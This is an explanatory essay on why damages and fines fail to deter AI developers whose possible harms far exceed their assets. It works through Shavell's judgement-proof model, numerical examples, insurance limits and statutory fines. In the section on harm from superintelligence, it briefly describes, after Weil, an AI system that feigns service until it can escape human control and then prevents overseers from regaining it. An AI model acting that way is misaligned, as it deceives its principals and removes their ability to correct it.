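# Superintelligent AI and the limits of liability: why fines and damages cannot deter a developer that could never pay

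## What are damages and fines meant to do, and who is judgement-proof?

The judgement-proof problem is a weakness in accident law. A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to avoid that harm than a party that would have to pay in full. Legal economists analysed the problem in the 1980s, with hotel fires, oil spills and nuclear power stations in mind. It now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a company that builds very capable systems might cause harm worth many times what it owns, or harm so severe that no court remains to hear a claim.

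### Damages, fines and criminal penalties

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts enforce after the harm occurs. Much of it falls under tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs other than breaches of contract. The usual award is compensatory damages, meant to leave the victim as well off as if the injury had never happened. A court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. American courts consider punitive damages only in cases of malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits their ratio to the compensatory award, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

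Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that damages should also exceed the victim's loss when some injurers escape liability. If courts catch only one in four of the firms that dump toxic waste at night, each firm caught should pay four times the harm it caused, so that offenders pay, on average, for the full harm they cause.

Fines go to the state and need not match anyone's loss. Criminal law can add imprisonment, which can punish people who have no money left to lose but costs society a lot. Shavell (2003) therefore argues in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* that the state should generally use monetary sanctions first and imprison people only once those sanctions have exhausted their wealth.

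### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a contractor blasts rock beside a road and a stone hits a passer-by. Under a negligence rule, the contractor pays only if it took less care than the law required, for example by not using heavy mats to hold down debris. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the ordinary rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities. Using explosives is the standard example, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* also gives the example of a neighbour keeping a pet tiger.

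An example with invented figures shows how strict liability and negligence differ. If each blast has a 2 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm, and mats costing $5,000 would halve that chance, the mats cut expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) from $20,000 to $10,000, so they are worth buying. A contractor under strict liability buys them because it keeps the saving. It also turns down any job worth less to it than $15,000, the price of the mats plus the remaining $10,000 of expected harm. Under negligence the contractor also buys the mats, because then it doesn't have to pay any damages. But it accepts any job worth more to it than the $5,000 price of the mats, and passers-by bear the remaining risk.

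Economists distinguish an injurer's care level (how much it spends on precautions) from its activity level (whether, and how much, it engages in the activity). Shavell shows that both negligence and strict liability can produce the right level of care when courts set the standard correctly and injurers can pay. But only strict liability also makes injurers take into account the harm that occurs even when they are careful.

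For AI, that residue may be the larger part. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. On Weil's reading of American law, a court hearing a negligence case against one would ask whether the company had run the usual tests and fitted the usual safeguards before release. It would probably not ask whether anyone should have trained and released such a poorly understood system, just as a court hearing a road accident case asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth making. Weil wants courts to hold frontier developers liable for harm even when they took reasonable care, as courts already do with people who use dynamite.

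### Deterrence and compensation

The contractor's calculation is what economists mean by deterrence. A party that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will treat that harm as its own loss and take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know how to blast rock safely. It measures the harm afterwards and orders the contractor to pay, leaving the contractor, who knows about blasting, to decide which precautions to take. Weil's case for AI liability relies on this division of labour. He argues in the AXRP interview that neither governments nor the leading companies yet know how to make an advanced system safe, and he wants the companies to be responsible for finding out because they have most of the expertise.

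Liability is also meant to compensate victims, which the traditional view treats as its main purpose. Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, argues that the economic justification for liability has to be safer behaviour, because insurance compensates victims more cheaply than lawsuits do. Several estimates that Shavell cites put legal and administrative expenses at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

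The sum needed to compensate can also differ from the sum needed to deter. Courts tend to base damages for a death on the earnings the person would have had, discounted to the present, so damages for the death of a small child or an elderly person are low. They may be adequate as insurance, since such a death does not usually leave the family in need of money, but they are far too low to deter. Shavell would have the state collect a fine on top of them.

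Compensation and deterrence also fail differently when an injurer cannot pay. The victim's own insurer can still compensate them, or a public fund can, like those some American states have kept for people hurt by uninsured drivers. These payments do not restore deterrence, because the injurer decided how much care to take before the accident, based on what it stood to lose. The failure of deterrence can also stay hidden for a long time, because a company that skimps on precautions against a rare disaster may look much like a careful one until the disaster comes.

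### Who is judgement-proof?

A party is judgement-proof when it cannot pay the full amount for which it is legally liable. Some lawyers use the term only for people with no assets at all, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the wider sense. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 is no worse off being liable for $100,000 than for $30,000, since either takes everything it has. Whether a party is judgement-proof therefore depends on the size of the harm as much as on the party's wealth. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which could pay for most accidents at a power station but is judgement-proof against a nuclear accident that costs billions.

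The most obvious reason a defendant may be judgement-proof is that it has few assets. Limited liability adds to the problem, because shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not normally owe its debts beyond that. Courts sometimes make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, and require a shareholder, which may be a parent company, to pay for the company's wrongs. Founders also don't have to put in much money. Shavell noted in 1986 that American state statutes typically required no minimum capital to set up a company, and gave Delaware as an example. So a firm with little money can take on a dangerous activity, and a wealthy group can place the activity in a subsidiary that owns little.

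Once claims exceed a company's assets and insurance, the claimants share what there is and the rest goes unpaid. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get.

The economic analysis of judgement-proof defendants goes back to J. S. Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), which left out liability insurance. Shavell's 1986 article added insurance and separated the decision to engage in a risky activity from the decision about how much care to take. Mitja Kovač, a scholar of law and economics, has since applied the analysis to superintelligent AI, and Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller AI accidents as a way around the judgement-proof problem.

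### Harm from superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains, though statutes and bills define it differently. A less capable model could also make its developer judgement-proof if it helped someone black out a large city or release a biological weapon. Superintelligence adds the possibility of harm that is irreversible or affects everyone.

After most accidents, people investigate, repair the damage and switch off the faulty machine, which they can do only if they still control it. Weil describes an AI system that pretends to serve its users until it has a chance to escape human control. A system more capable than its overseers might be good at finding that chance and at stopping them from regaining control, with human extinction as the most extreme outcome.

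In the AXRP interview, Weil calls harms of this order "practically non-compensable", a term he uses for several different problems. One is an award too large for the developer or any insurer to pay, which a richer defendant or a bigger insurance policy might in principle solve. But no amount of money set aside beforehand would help if extinction left no plaintiff or a collapse of order left no working court, because there would be no judgment to pay.

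A developer already has a reason not to destroy the world, since its own staff would die too. Weil accepts this but thinks the incentive is too weak, because people care less about losing their own lives than they should about losing eight billion lives and all future civilisation. In Weil's view, the law should make up the difference.

The likelihood of such harm is disputed. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet Weil, who takes the risk seriously, says there is no clear agreement on its size or timing. The argument about liability assumes the risk exists and does not try to prove it. If a developer's system could do harm of this kind, the prospect of paying for it afterwards gives the developer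 little or no reason to prevent it, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. A higher chance does, however, make this gap in deterrence more worrying.

### Sanctions for harm and sanctions for breaking a rule

Tort damages are harm-triggered, meaning they are owed only after harm occurs, but a fine can be imposed without any harm. In an example from Shavell, the law requires hotels to install sprinklers, and the state fines a hotel that opens without them whether or not a fire ever breaks out. The fine is a rule-triggered sanction because it punishes the breach of an ex ante rule, which is a rule that applies before harm occurs, such as a licence condition or a ban. Criminal law uses both kinds of sanction, since it punishes attempted murder but punishes murder more severely. The state can also prevent the act itself, for instance by refusing a nuclear power station permission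 to operate.

When a party has limited means, it matters a great deal whether the law penalises a harmful act itself or only the harm that results. In Shavell's example, a person would gain 50 from an act that has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act does more harm than good. If the law penalises only the harm, the person has a 10 per cent chance of losing what he owns, which deters him only if he owns at least 500. A certain fine of 100 for the act would deter him if he owned at least 50. The poorer the party and the less likely the harm, the greater the advantage of penalising the act. For irreversible harm, it matters even more that the fine can be imposed while there is still a court to impose it.

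Forbidding dangerous conduct before it causes harm requires the state to know what to forbid and to catch those who do it. Shavell argues that the less a government knows about a danger, compared with the people who create it, the stronger the case for waiting until harm reveals it. Anthropic made a related argument to California lawmakers in 2024 when it opposed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, as then drafted. It asked them to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and pointed out that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research. Weil agrees that regulators are badly placed to write detailed safety rules, and thinks no rules could ensure safety short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. But he also points out that Anthropic's alternative, liability after a catastrophe, cannot address the risk of extinction, which the company's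 own chief executive had publicly acknowledged.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists inability to pay as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation, along with the state's relative knowledge, the chance that an injurer escapes suit, and administrative cost. Regulation backed only by fines has the same problem as liability, because a fine also depends on the violator's ability to pay. The fine in the worked example deters the person because he owns at least as much as he would gain from the act. A fine would not deter a developer that expected to gain more from a forbidden system than everything it owned, and to keep the gain. Where sanctions are this weak, Shavell favours preventing the act, and he suggests an injunction, a court order to stop, against a firm that could do great harm and has few assets.

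## How does limited ability to pay reduce care?

Shavell's 1986 article presents a small mathematical model of the judgement-proof problem, in which an injurer weighs the cost of care against what it would lose in an accident.

### Shavell's model

Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, h the harm an accident would do, and y the injurer's assets. More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. Assume that liability is strict and that the injurer is risk-neutral, which means it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 the same as a certain loss of $1.

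Society wants the level of care that makes the cost of care plus the expected harm as small as possible:

x + p(x)h

This total is lowest when one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. That condition is 1 + p′(x)h = 0, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as care increases (a negative number).

An injurer whose assets y are less than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y, which gives the condition 1 + p′(x)y = 0. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives both conditions in this simple form. Shavell's version also covers injurers who dislike risk.

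Suppose a firm owns $10 million and could do $100 million of harm. A precaution that costs $1 and lowers the probability of an accident by one in 50 million reduces expected harm by $2, so it is worth taking from society's point of view. But it reduces the firm's own expected loss by only 20 cents, so the firm doesn't take it. If the firm owned $5 million, the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only 10 cents, and the firm would also skip some precautions that it would take with $10 million. Shavell proves that care rises with assets under strict liability, and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

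The harm h does not appear in the firm's condition, so once h exceeds the firm's assets y, a larger h changes how much care society wants but not how much the firm takes. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a chance of escaping a lawsuit works differently. If courts catch half of all injurers, each one expects to pay half of the harm it does, so a bigger accident still costs it more. Limited assets instead cap the payment.

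*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposes rules for AI developers modelled on those for nuclear power, defends a legal cap on damages by arguing that it need not make developers less careful, because insolvency already limits what they pay. This defence works only if the cap is at least as high as what the developer could otherwise pay.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are assumed, including the developer's assets. Suppose a new AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer spends nothing on safety, and that spending x lowers the chance to

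p(x) = 1% × e^(−x/k), with k = $1 billion

where e is about 2.718. Each further $2.3 billion then removes 90 per cent of the remaining risk.

With this formula, p′(x) equals −p(x)/k, so the level of care is best when p(x) = k/S, where S is the sum at stake. The developer keeps spending until the remaining risk equals $1 billion divided by what it could lose. If that fraction is 1 per cent or more, the developer spends nothing, because the risk is already that low.

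| Sum at stake | Spending on care | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion or less | Nothing | 1% |
| $300 billion | $1.1 billion | 0.33% |
| $1 trillion | $2.3 billion | 0.1% |
| $10 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.01% |
| $80 quadrillion | $13.6 billion | 1 in 80 million |

The last row shows how much society would want the developer to spend if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people and each life counted as $10 million. A developer with $1 trillion to lose stops spending at $2.3 billion. Spending another $11.3 billion would remove about $80 trillion of expected harm. But the developer's own expected loss is already only $1 billion (a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion), so it would pay $11.3 billion to save at most $1 billion.

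That expected loss is $1 billion whether the catastrophe would do $1 trillion, $10 trillion or $80 quadrillion of harm. A change to the system that made the catastrophe ten times worse, but no more likely, would leave the developer's expected loss the same.

The amounts depend heavily on k, which measures how expensive safety is. If k were $10 billion, the developer with $1 trillion would spend nothing, while society would want it to spend about $113 billion. If k were $100 million, the developer would spend about $460 million, while society would want it to spend about $1.6 billion. But as long as the developer spends anything, the risk it leaves is 80,000 times the risk society would accept, because $80 quadrillion is 80,000 times $1 trillion.

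The example also assumes that the developer would certainly have to pay the $1 trillion. If it had a 50 per cent chance of escaping liability, it would act as if it had $500 billion to lose, spend $1.6 billion and leave a risk of 0.2 per cent. If no court survived the catastrophe, the developer would pay no damages.

### Putting a price on extinction

The $10 million figure is what economists call the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks, or from the extra wages people demand for taking them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

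Using this figure for extinction is contested, partly because it is a price for small, separate risks rather than for the death of everyone at once. Few people would accept certain death for $10 million. The total for everyone alive is also hundreds of times the world's yearly output, so nobody could pay it. Poorer people pay less for safety because they have less money, so an analyst must either give their lives a lower value, which many people find offensive, or use a single figure that doesn't match what they would pay.

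The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Philosophers disagree about whether their absence would be a loss, but if it is, it could be far larger than the loss of the people now alive. Others object to setting any price, because they think a company has no right to impose such a risk on people for its own gain, whatever the result of the calculation.

In the worked example, the amount society would want spent on care changes much less than the price put on a life. At $1 million a life, society would want $11.3 billion of care instead of $13.6 billion. If the loss were a thousand times $80 quadrillion, society would want about $20.5 billion. In both cases, the developer with $1 trillion would still spend $2.3 billion. Someone who rejects any finite price can't use the formula and would have to set a maximum acceptable risk in some other way.

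### Whether to build the system at all

Limited assets also affect the activity level. Shavell notes that a risk-neutral injurer will engage in an activity whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)y, the cost of care plus the injurer's expected loss. The activity is socially desirable only if its benefit exceeds x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

In the worked example, the developer with less to lose takes less care and is also more willing to build. The developer with $1 trillion spends $2.3 billion on care and faces an expected loss of $1 billion, so it will build any system worth more than $3.3 billion to it. With that much care, the expected harm is $80 trillion. The developer with $100 billion takes no care and faces the same expected loss, so it will build any system worth more than $1 billion to it, although the expected harm is $800 trillion.

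Too little care can turn a good project into a very bad one. In the example, spending $13.6 billion on care reduces the expected harm to $1 billion, so a system valued at $20 billion would be worth building, but not with the level of care the developer would actually choose.

These comparisons count only the developer's own benefit, but an AI system may also benefit people who pay the developer nothing. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* gives this as a reason to keep insurance premiums for AI developers affordable. It also argues that raising liability above about $200 billion would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. That would be true if developers had no useful precautions left to take, but in the worked example they still do. A developer that could lose $200 billion spends $0.7 billion on care, while one that could lose $1 trillion spends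 $2.3 billion.

### When limited assets lead to more care

In Shavell's model care costs effort, like a driver's attention, and does not use up the injurer's assets. But safety researchers and test runs cost money. In 1990 the economist T. R. Beard showed that this can change the result, and Miceli and Segerson give a simpler version of his argument. An injurer that spends x on care has only y − x left to lose, so it minimises x + p(x)(y − x). Its condition is then

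−p′(x)(y − x) = 1 − p(x)

The right-hand side is what another dollar of care really costs the injurer. It is less than a dollar because, if an accident happens, that dollar would have gone to the victims anyway. The victims in effect subsidise the injurer's care, and the subsidy can be large enough that the injurer spends more on care than society would want. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, mentions that this subsidy works against the usual judgement-proof problem.

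The subsidy to care is small for rare catastrophes. It equals the probability of the accident, so at a risk of 1 per cent it is one cent on each dollar spent. Money spent on care also leaves the injurer with less to lose, and *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) shows that an injurer with few assets may therefore take even less care than in Shavell's model. In the worked example, the two effects nearly cancel out. With both included, the developer with $1 trillion spends about $1 million less on care, out of $2.3 billion.

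Overspending on care also requires assets close to the size of the harm. Suppose the catastrophe would do $2 trillion of harm and, with the right amount of care, would have a probability of 0.05 per cent. The conditions above imply that a developer would overspend only if its assets were more than the cost of that care plus 99.95 per cent of the harm. Beard's result therefore matters most for fairly likely accidents that an injurer could almost pay for.

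Injurers often choose both how much money and how much effort to put into care. Friehe and Tabbach, in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, show that injurers who cannot pay full damages may then spend more money on care than is ideal, under both strict liability and negligence.

Risk aversion leads to another exception. A risk-averse person would rather lose $1 for certain than face a 1 per cent chance of losing $100. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that some risk-averse injurers that can't pay in full take more care than some that can. An accident takes everything from an injurer that can't pay in full, so the more it owns, the more it has to lose. An injurer that can pay loses the same amount however rich it is, but that loss may hurt less as it gets richer, so it may take less care.

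In Friehe's numerical example, the harm is 10, and injurers with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than injurers with assets of 15.6 or more. The more careful injurers cannot pay for the full harm, but they own nearly enough to do so. The example therefore gives no reason to expect extra care from a developer whose assets are a tiny fraction of the harm it could cause.

### Negligence and strict liability

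In Shavell's model, an injurer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has a stronger reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability, because taking the required care frees it from liability instead of only making an accident less likely. It will therefore meet the negligence standard even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm, whereas strict liability would already lead it to take too little care.

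For the catastrophe that does $2 trillion of harm, the same risk formula puts the right amount of care at $3.0 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.05 per cent. Under strict liability, a developer with $1 trillion spends $2.3 billion on care and faces expected damages of $1 billion, for a total of $3.3 billion. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it spends the required $3.0 billion on care, so it chooses that cheaper option. With this formula, negligence produces the right care as long as the developer's assets are at least about 37 per cent of the harm, or $736 billion here, while strict liability requires assets equal to the full $2 trillion.

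If extinction is priced at $80 quadrillion, 37 per cent of that is about $29 quadrillion, more than any developer could own. The required care would cost $13.6 billion, so a developer with $1 trillion would rather break the rule, at an expected cost of $3.3 billion. A court might do better by requiring less care, and Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest note that the best standard for judgement-proof injurers may be lower than for others. In the example, the developer would comply with a standard that cost just under $3.3 billion, which would reduce the risk to about 0.04 per cent. It would ignore the stricter standard, leaving a risk of 0.1 per cent.

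The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts treat causation. In Shavell's model, a negligent injurer pays for every accident it has. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that real defendants can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if they had taken proper care, which lowers the expected cost of being negligent. In the example of the $2 trillion catastrophe, the developer with $1 trillion would be liable only for the 0.05 percentage points of risk that its negligence added, an expected loss of $0.5 billion. With the $2.3 billion it spends on care, its total cost is $2.8 billion, less than the $3.0 billion cost of complying. It therefore takes the same care as it would under strict liability.

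When care costs money, this version of negligence can do worse than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) reaches a similar result. When care takes effort, risk-averse injurers take more care under negligence, as Shavell's model would suggest, but when care costs money, both risk-averse injurers and companies take more care under strict liability. Frontier developers are companies, and much of their care costs money, so Shavell's preference for negligence may not apply to them. After a disaster, a developer could also argue that one more test would not have prevented it, and victims might find that hard to disprove when nobody fully understands why the system failed.

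### Precautions that limit the size of a disaster

The kind of care discussed so far, such as fitting a ship with radar, makes accidents less likely but not less harmful. Other precautions, such as lifeboats, reduce the harm when an accident happens. For AI, testing a model before release might make a catastrophe less likely, while a reliable way to shut the model down might limit the damage.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that judgement-proof injurers have especially weak reasons to take precautions that reduce the size of the harm. In their example, an injurer has assets of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident. If taking less care doubles the harm from 120 to 240, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24, but the injurer still expects to pay 10. If it doubles the probability instead, the expected harm also rises to 24, but the injurer expects to pay 20. The injurer therefore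 has some reason to prevent accidents but none to make them smaller, unless it can reduce the harm to less than its assets.

*Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (2003) finds that when care only reduces the size of the harm, an injurer takes either the right amount or none. Suppose a developer with $1 trillion faces a 0.1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and a shutdown system would cost $500 million. If the system would cut the harm to $2 trillion, it would reduce expected harm by $8 billion but save the developer nothing, because the damages would still exceed its $1 trillion. If it would cut the harm to $200 billion, the developer would save $800 million in expected damages and would buy it.

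Some injurers could pay for the harm they cause if they took the right precautions, but they choose not to take them. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that a shipowner might save money by leaving out the lifeboats and then spend more than the ideal amount on radar, because any accident would now bankrupt it. A developer in the same position might spend heavily on testing its models and nothing on containing a failure. Its high safety spending would be a poor guide to how well it protected other people.

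### Arranging to have little to lose

In the models above, y is fixed, but a company can choose how much to leave for victims to collect. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s. A taxi medallion, the licence to operate a cab, was worth about $275,000, and owners borrowed so much against their medallions that little was left for accident victims. Some owners also split large fleets into many small companies, each with only two or three medallions. One man permanently disabled by a taxi won $3.2 million from a jury and settled for $132,000.

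Che and Spier explain the effect on care with an example. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which will bring in $200 of income. An accident would do $1,000 of harm, and care costing $18 would reduce its probability from 20 to 10 per cent. The loan is senior debt, which a bankrupt company must repay before it pays accident victims. The lender would therefore get the medallion, and the victims could claim only the $200. The entrepreneur would still take care, because spending $18 reduces his expected loss by $20.

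But he can also borrow $200 against the income and spend the money before any accident happens. That leaves nothing for victims to claim, so he has no reason to spend $18 on care. Che and Spier show that even a firm that could have paid for all the harm may make itself judgement-proof in this way. How far it does this depends on how cheaply it can put the borrowed money out of victims' reach, for example by paying dividends. The firm may even go ahead with a project that does more harm than good.

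The same model applies to a company that rents its equipment from a parent company. If a frontier developer rented its data centres from its parent, or borrowed heavily against them, the sum at stake in the worked example could be much smaller than the value of the business. In that example, a developer that reduced the sum at stake from $1 trillion to $100 billion would stop spending on safety.

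One possible remedy, paying victims before lenders, can itself reduce care. In the taxi example, it would stop the extra borrowing, but the lender would charge about 11 per cent interest to cover the risk of not being repaid. The entrepreneur would then keep only $167 if there were no accident, so taking care would be worth only $16.70 to him, less than the $18 it costs. Making lenders liable for the harm would raise the interest rate and weaken his incentive further.

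Che and Spier instead propose that lenders be repaid before victims only up to the amount the business needs, $300 here, and that any further loans be repaid after victims' claims. The entrepreneur would then borrow only $300 and take care. Their rule stops a firm from putting more of its assets out of victims' reach, but it doesn't add to what the firm has. A state could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may also keep out firms whose activities would be worthwhile.

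## How far do possible harms exceed what a developer can lose?

The worked example assumed that the developer had $1 trillion to lose. A real developer could pay victims from its cash and insurance, by selling its other assets, and by borrowing or raising money from investors. These sums differ greatly between frontier AI companies and have changed quickly for the youngest ones.

### What developers could pay

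*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers how frontier developers would cope with an unexpected bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would almost certainly have survived it in mid-2025, when each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions.

The start-ups were much weaker financially. Anthropic had annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but by one estimate it lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. A $20 billion bill would probably have bankrupted most of the start-ups, although OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if the disaster had not scared investors away.

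Both companies are now far larger. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to one unnamed source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (August 2026). OpenAI's recurring revenue was just under $70 billion a year, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). The same month, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

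A company that can raise $30 billion for growth could probably find $20 billion to pay a court judgment, but $125 billion would be much harder to find. That is almost two years of OpenAI's revenue at the reported rate, before expenses.

Selling assets might not raise much either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that the start-ups' assets were mostly algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which usually fetch less in a bankruptcy than data centres would. Staff can leave, and California does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft in 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The model that caused the disaster might be worth nothing, since few buyers would want it and the government might forbid its sale.

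A developer with a rich backer may still be unable to pay for the harm it causes. In 2025 Elon Musk was worth about $374 billion, far more than his AI company xAI, but limited liability would normally have protected his fortune from claims against the company. xAI also controlled a very large supercomputer, but it was unclear whether the company owned or rented its 200,000 Nvidia chips.

### Insurance limits and exclusions

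The largest liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to cover a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several such policies, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets its upper limit at $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus (their assets minus what they owe) of about $1.1 trillion, and that money supports every other policy they have sold.

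A developer's existing insurance policies may not cover a catastrophe. They almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so an AI-assisted attack on a power grid might be uninsured. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error. If one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits against a company with a $5 million limit per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

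Insurance covers smaller accidents better. Brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the harms AI has caused so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. Few policies mention AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. However, insurers have started to explicitly exclude AI, which could reduce this cover too.

### Why a valuation overstates what victims could collect

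OpenAI's valuation of $1.4 trillion is an estimate of what all its shares are worth, not money the company holds. At that valuation, $30 billion buys about 2 per cent of the company, and the total is calculated by pricing every other share at the same rate. Investors pay this price because they expect large future profits. A disaster could end those profits if customers left, governments shut down the company's models and lenders demanded their money back, just as victims filed their claims.

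Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is valued at $1.4 trillion. It has $60 billion in cash and equipment it can sell, and owes $40 billion to lenders who have first claim on those assets. If a disaster destroys the rest of the business, victims can collect $20 billion, about 1.4 per cent of the valuation. They would recover more if the business survived, because a bankruptcy court could give them shares in the reorganised company.

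Deterrence depends on what the owners lose, which may be much more than victims collect. In this example the owners lose the entire $1.4 trillion, so they have a strong reason to avoid the disaster. But they would lose all but $20 billion of that even without liability, because the disaster itself destroys the business. Liability adds only the remaining $20 billion to their loss.

A high valuation also gives owners a reason to take risks, because it reflects what they hope to gain by building more capable systems. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that the first company to release a highly capable general system could gain a disproportionate share of the market and better access to capital. A developer that slows down to work on safety may lose these advantages to a rival.

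### From a billion-dollar incident to extinction

The table compares several possible harms with the $20 billion insurance limit and with OpenAI's reported target valuation. The valuation is a high estimate of what the company could pay, because it assumes that the company keeps its value after the disaster.

| Harm | Approximate cost | Compared with $20 billion | Compared with $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
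| Billion-dollar incident | $1 billion | 5% | 0.07% |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 6 times | 9% |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | 500 times | 7 times |
| Coronavirus pandemic, US cost only | $16 trillion | 800 times | 11 times |
| Human extinction | $80 quadrillion | 4 million times | 57,000 times |

Lawmakers often class an AI accident as a catastrophe if it causes $1 billion in damage. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

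Friedman cites the estimates for Katrina and the pandemic to show why no single AI company could cover a large enough disaster. He suggests that someone could use an AI system to damage infrastructure on a larger scale than the hurricane did, or to spread a virus more contagious and deadly than the coronavirus. The costs of a million deaths and of extinction are based on the earlier example's value of $10 million per life, so the extinction figure has all the problems of putting a price on everyone's death.

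Courts would award less than some of these totals. A pandemic's cost includes income that people lose in a recession, for which they can rarely sue, and damages for a death are often well below $10 million. But even at $1 million per death, a million deaths would lead to $1 trillion in claims, more than the net assets of any developer considered here.

### Three ranges of harm

The harms in the table fall into three ranges, according to whether the developer can pay and whether a court can make it pay.

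Liability can deter in the ordinary way when the developer can pay for the harm and victims can prove their case. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably pay up to some tens of billions of dollars, and Alphabet perhaps a few hundred billion. A disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina could therefore bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic, while Alphabet could pay for it, provided that Alphabet itself is liable and not only a subsidiary.

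A disaster could cause more harm than the developer's assets could cover while courts still functioned. A million deaths would be an example, if government survived. Victims could win in court and still receive very little. If the developer had $20 billion left, families would get an average of $20,000 per death, minus legal costs.

Some harms would leave no working court, such as extinction or a collapse of government from which people recover only decades later. No particular sum of money marks the point at which courts stop working. American courts continued to work during a pandemic that cost an estimated $16 trillion, while a less expensive disaster that disabled power and communications for years might close them. Lawsuits over large disasters can also take many years, so both the courts and the company's assets would have to last that long.

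Liability for smaller disasters might still reduce the risk of one that no court would survive, if the same precautions prevent both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts some benefit of this kind. The benefit depends on which precautions developers take. Better testing might prevent disasters of every size, while a filter that blocks one kind of internet fraud would probably do nothing to prevent a loss of human control.

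Even when a foreign developer could afford to pay damages, victims may not be able to collect them. Weil notes that they may struggle to enforce a judgment if the developer has few assets in their country, as already happens with many cyberattacks. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments.

### Maximum fines

Fines for breaking AI safety rules are unrelated to the size of these harms. The table compares the maximum fines with yearly revenue of $70 billion, close to OpenAI's latest reported figure. The federal draft is not law, and the New York law takes effect in January 2027.

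| Law or draft | Maximum fine | Share of $70 billion in revenue | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more | 3%, or $2.1 billion | Breach of a duty |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0014% | Breach of a duty |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.0014% to 0.0043% | Breach of a duty |
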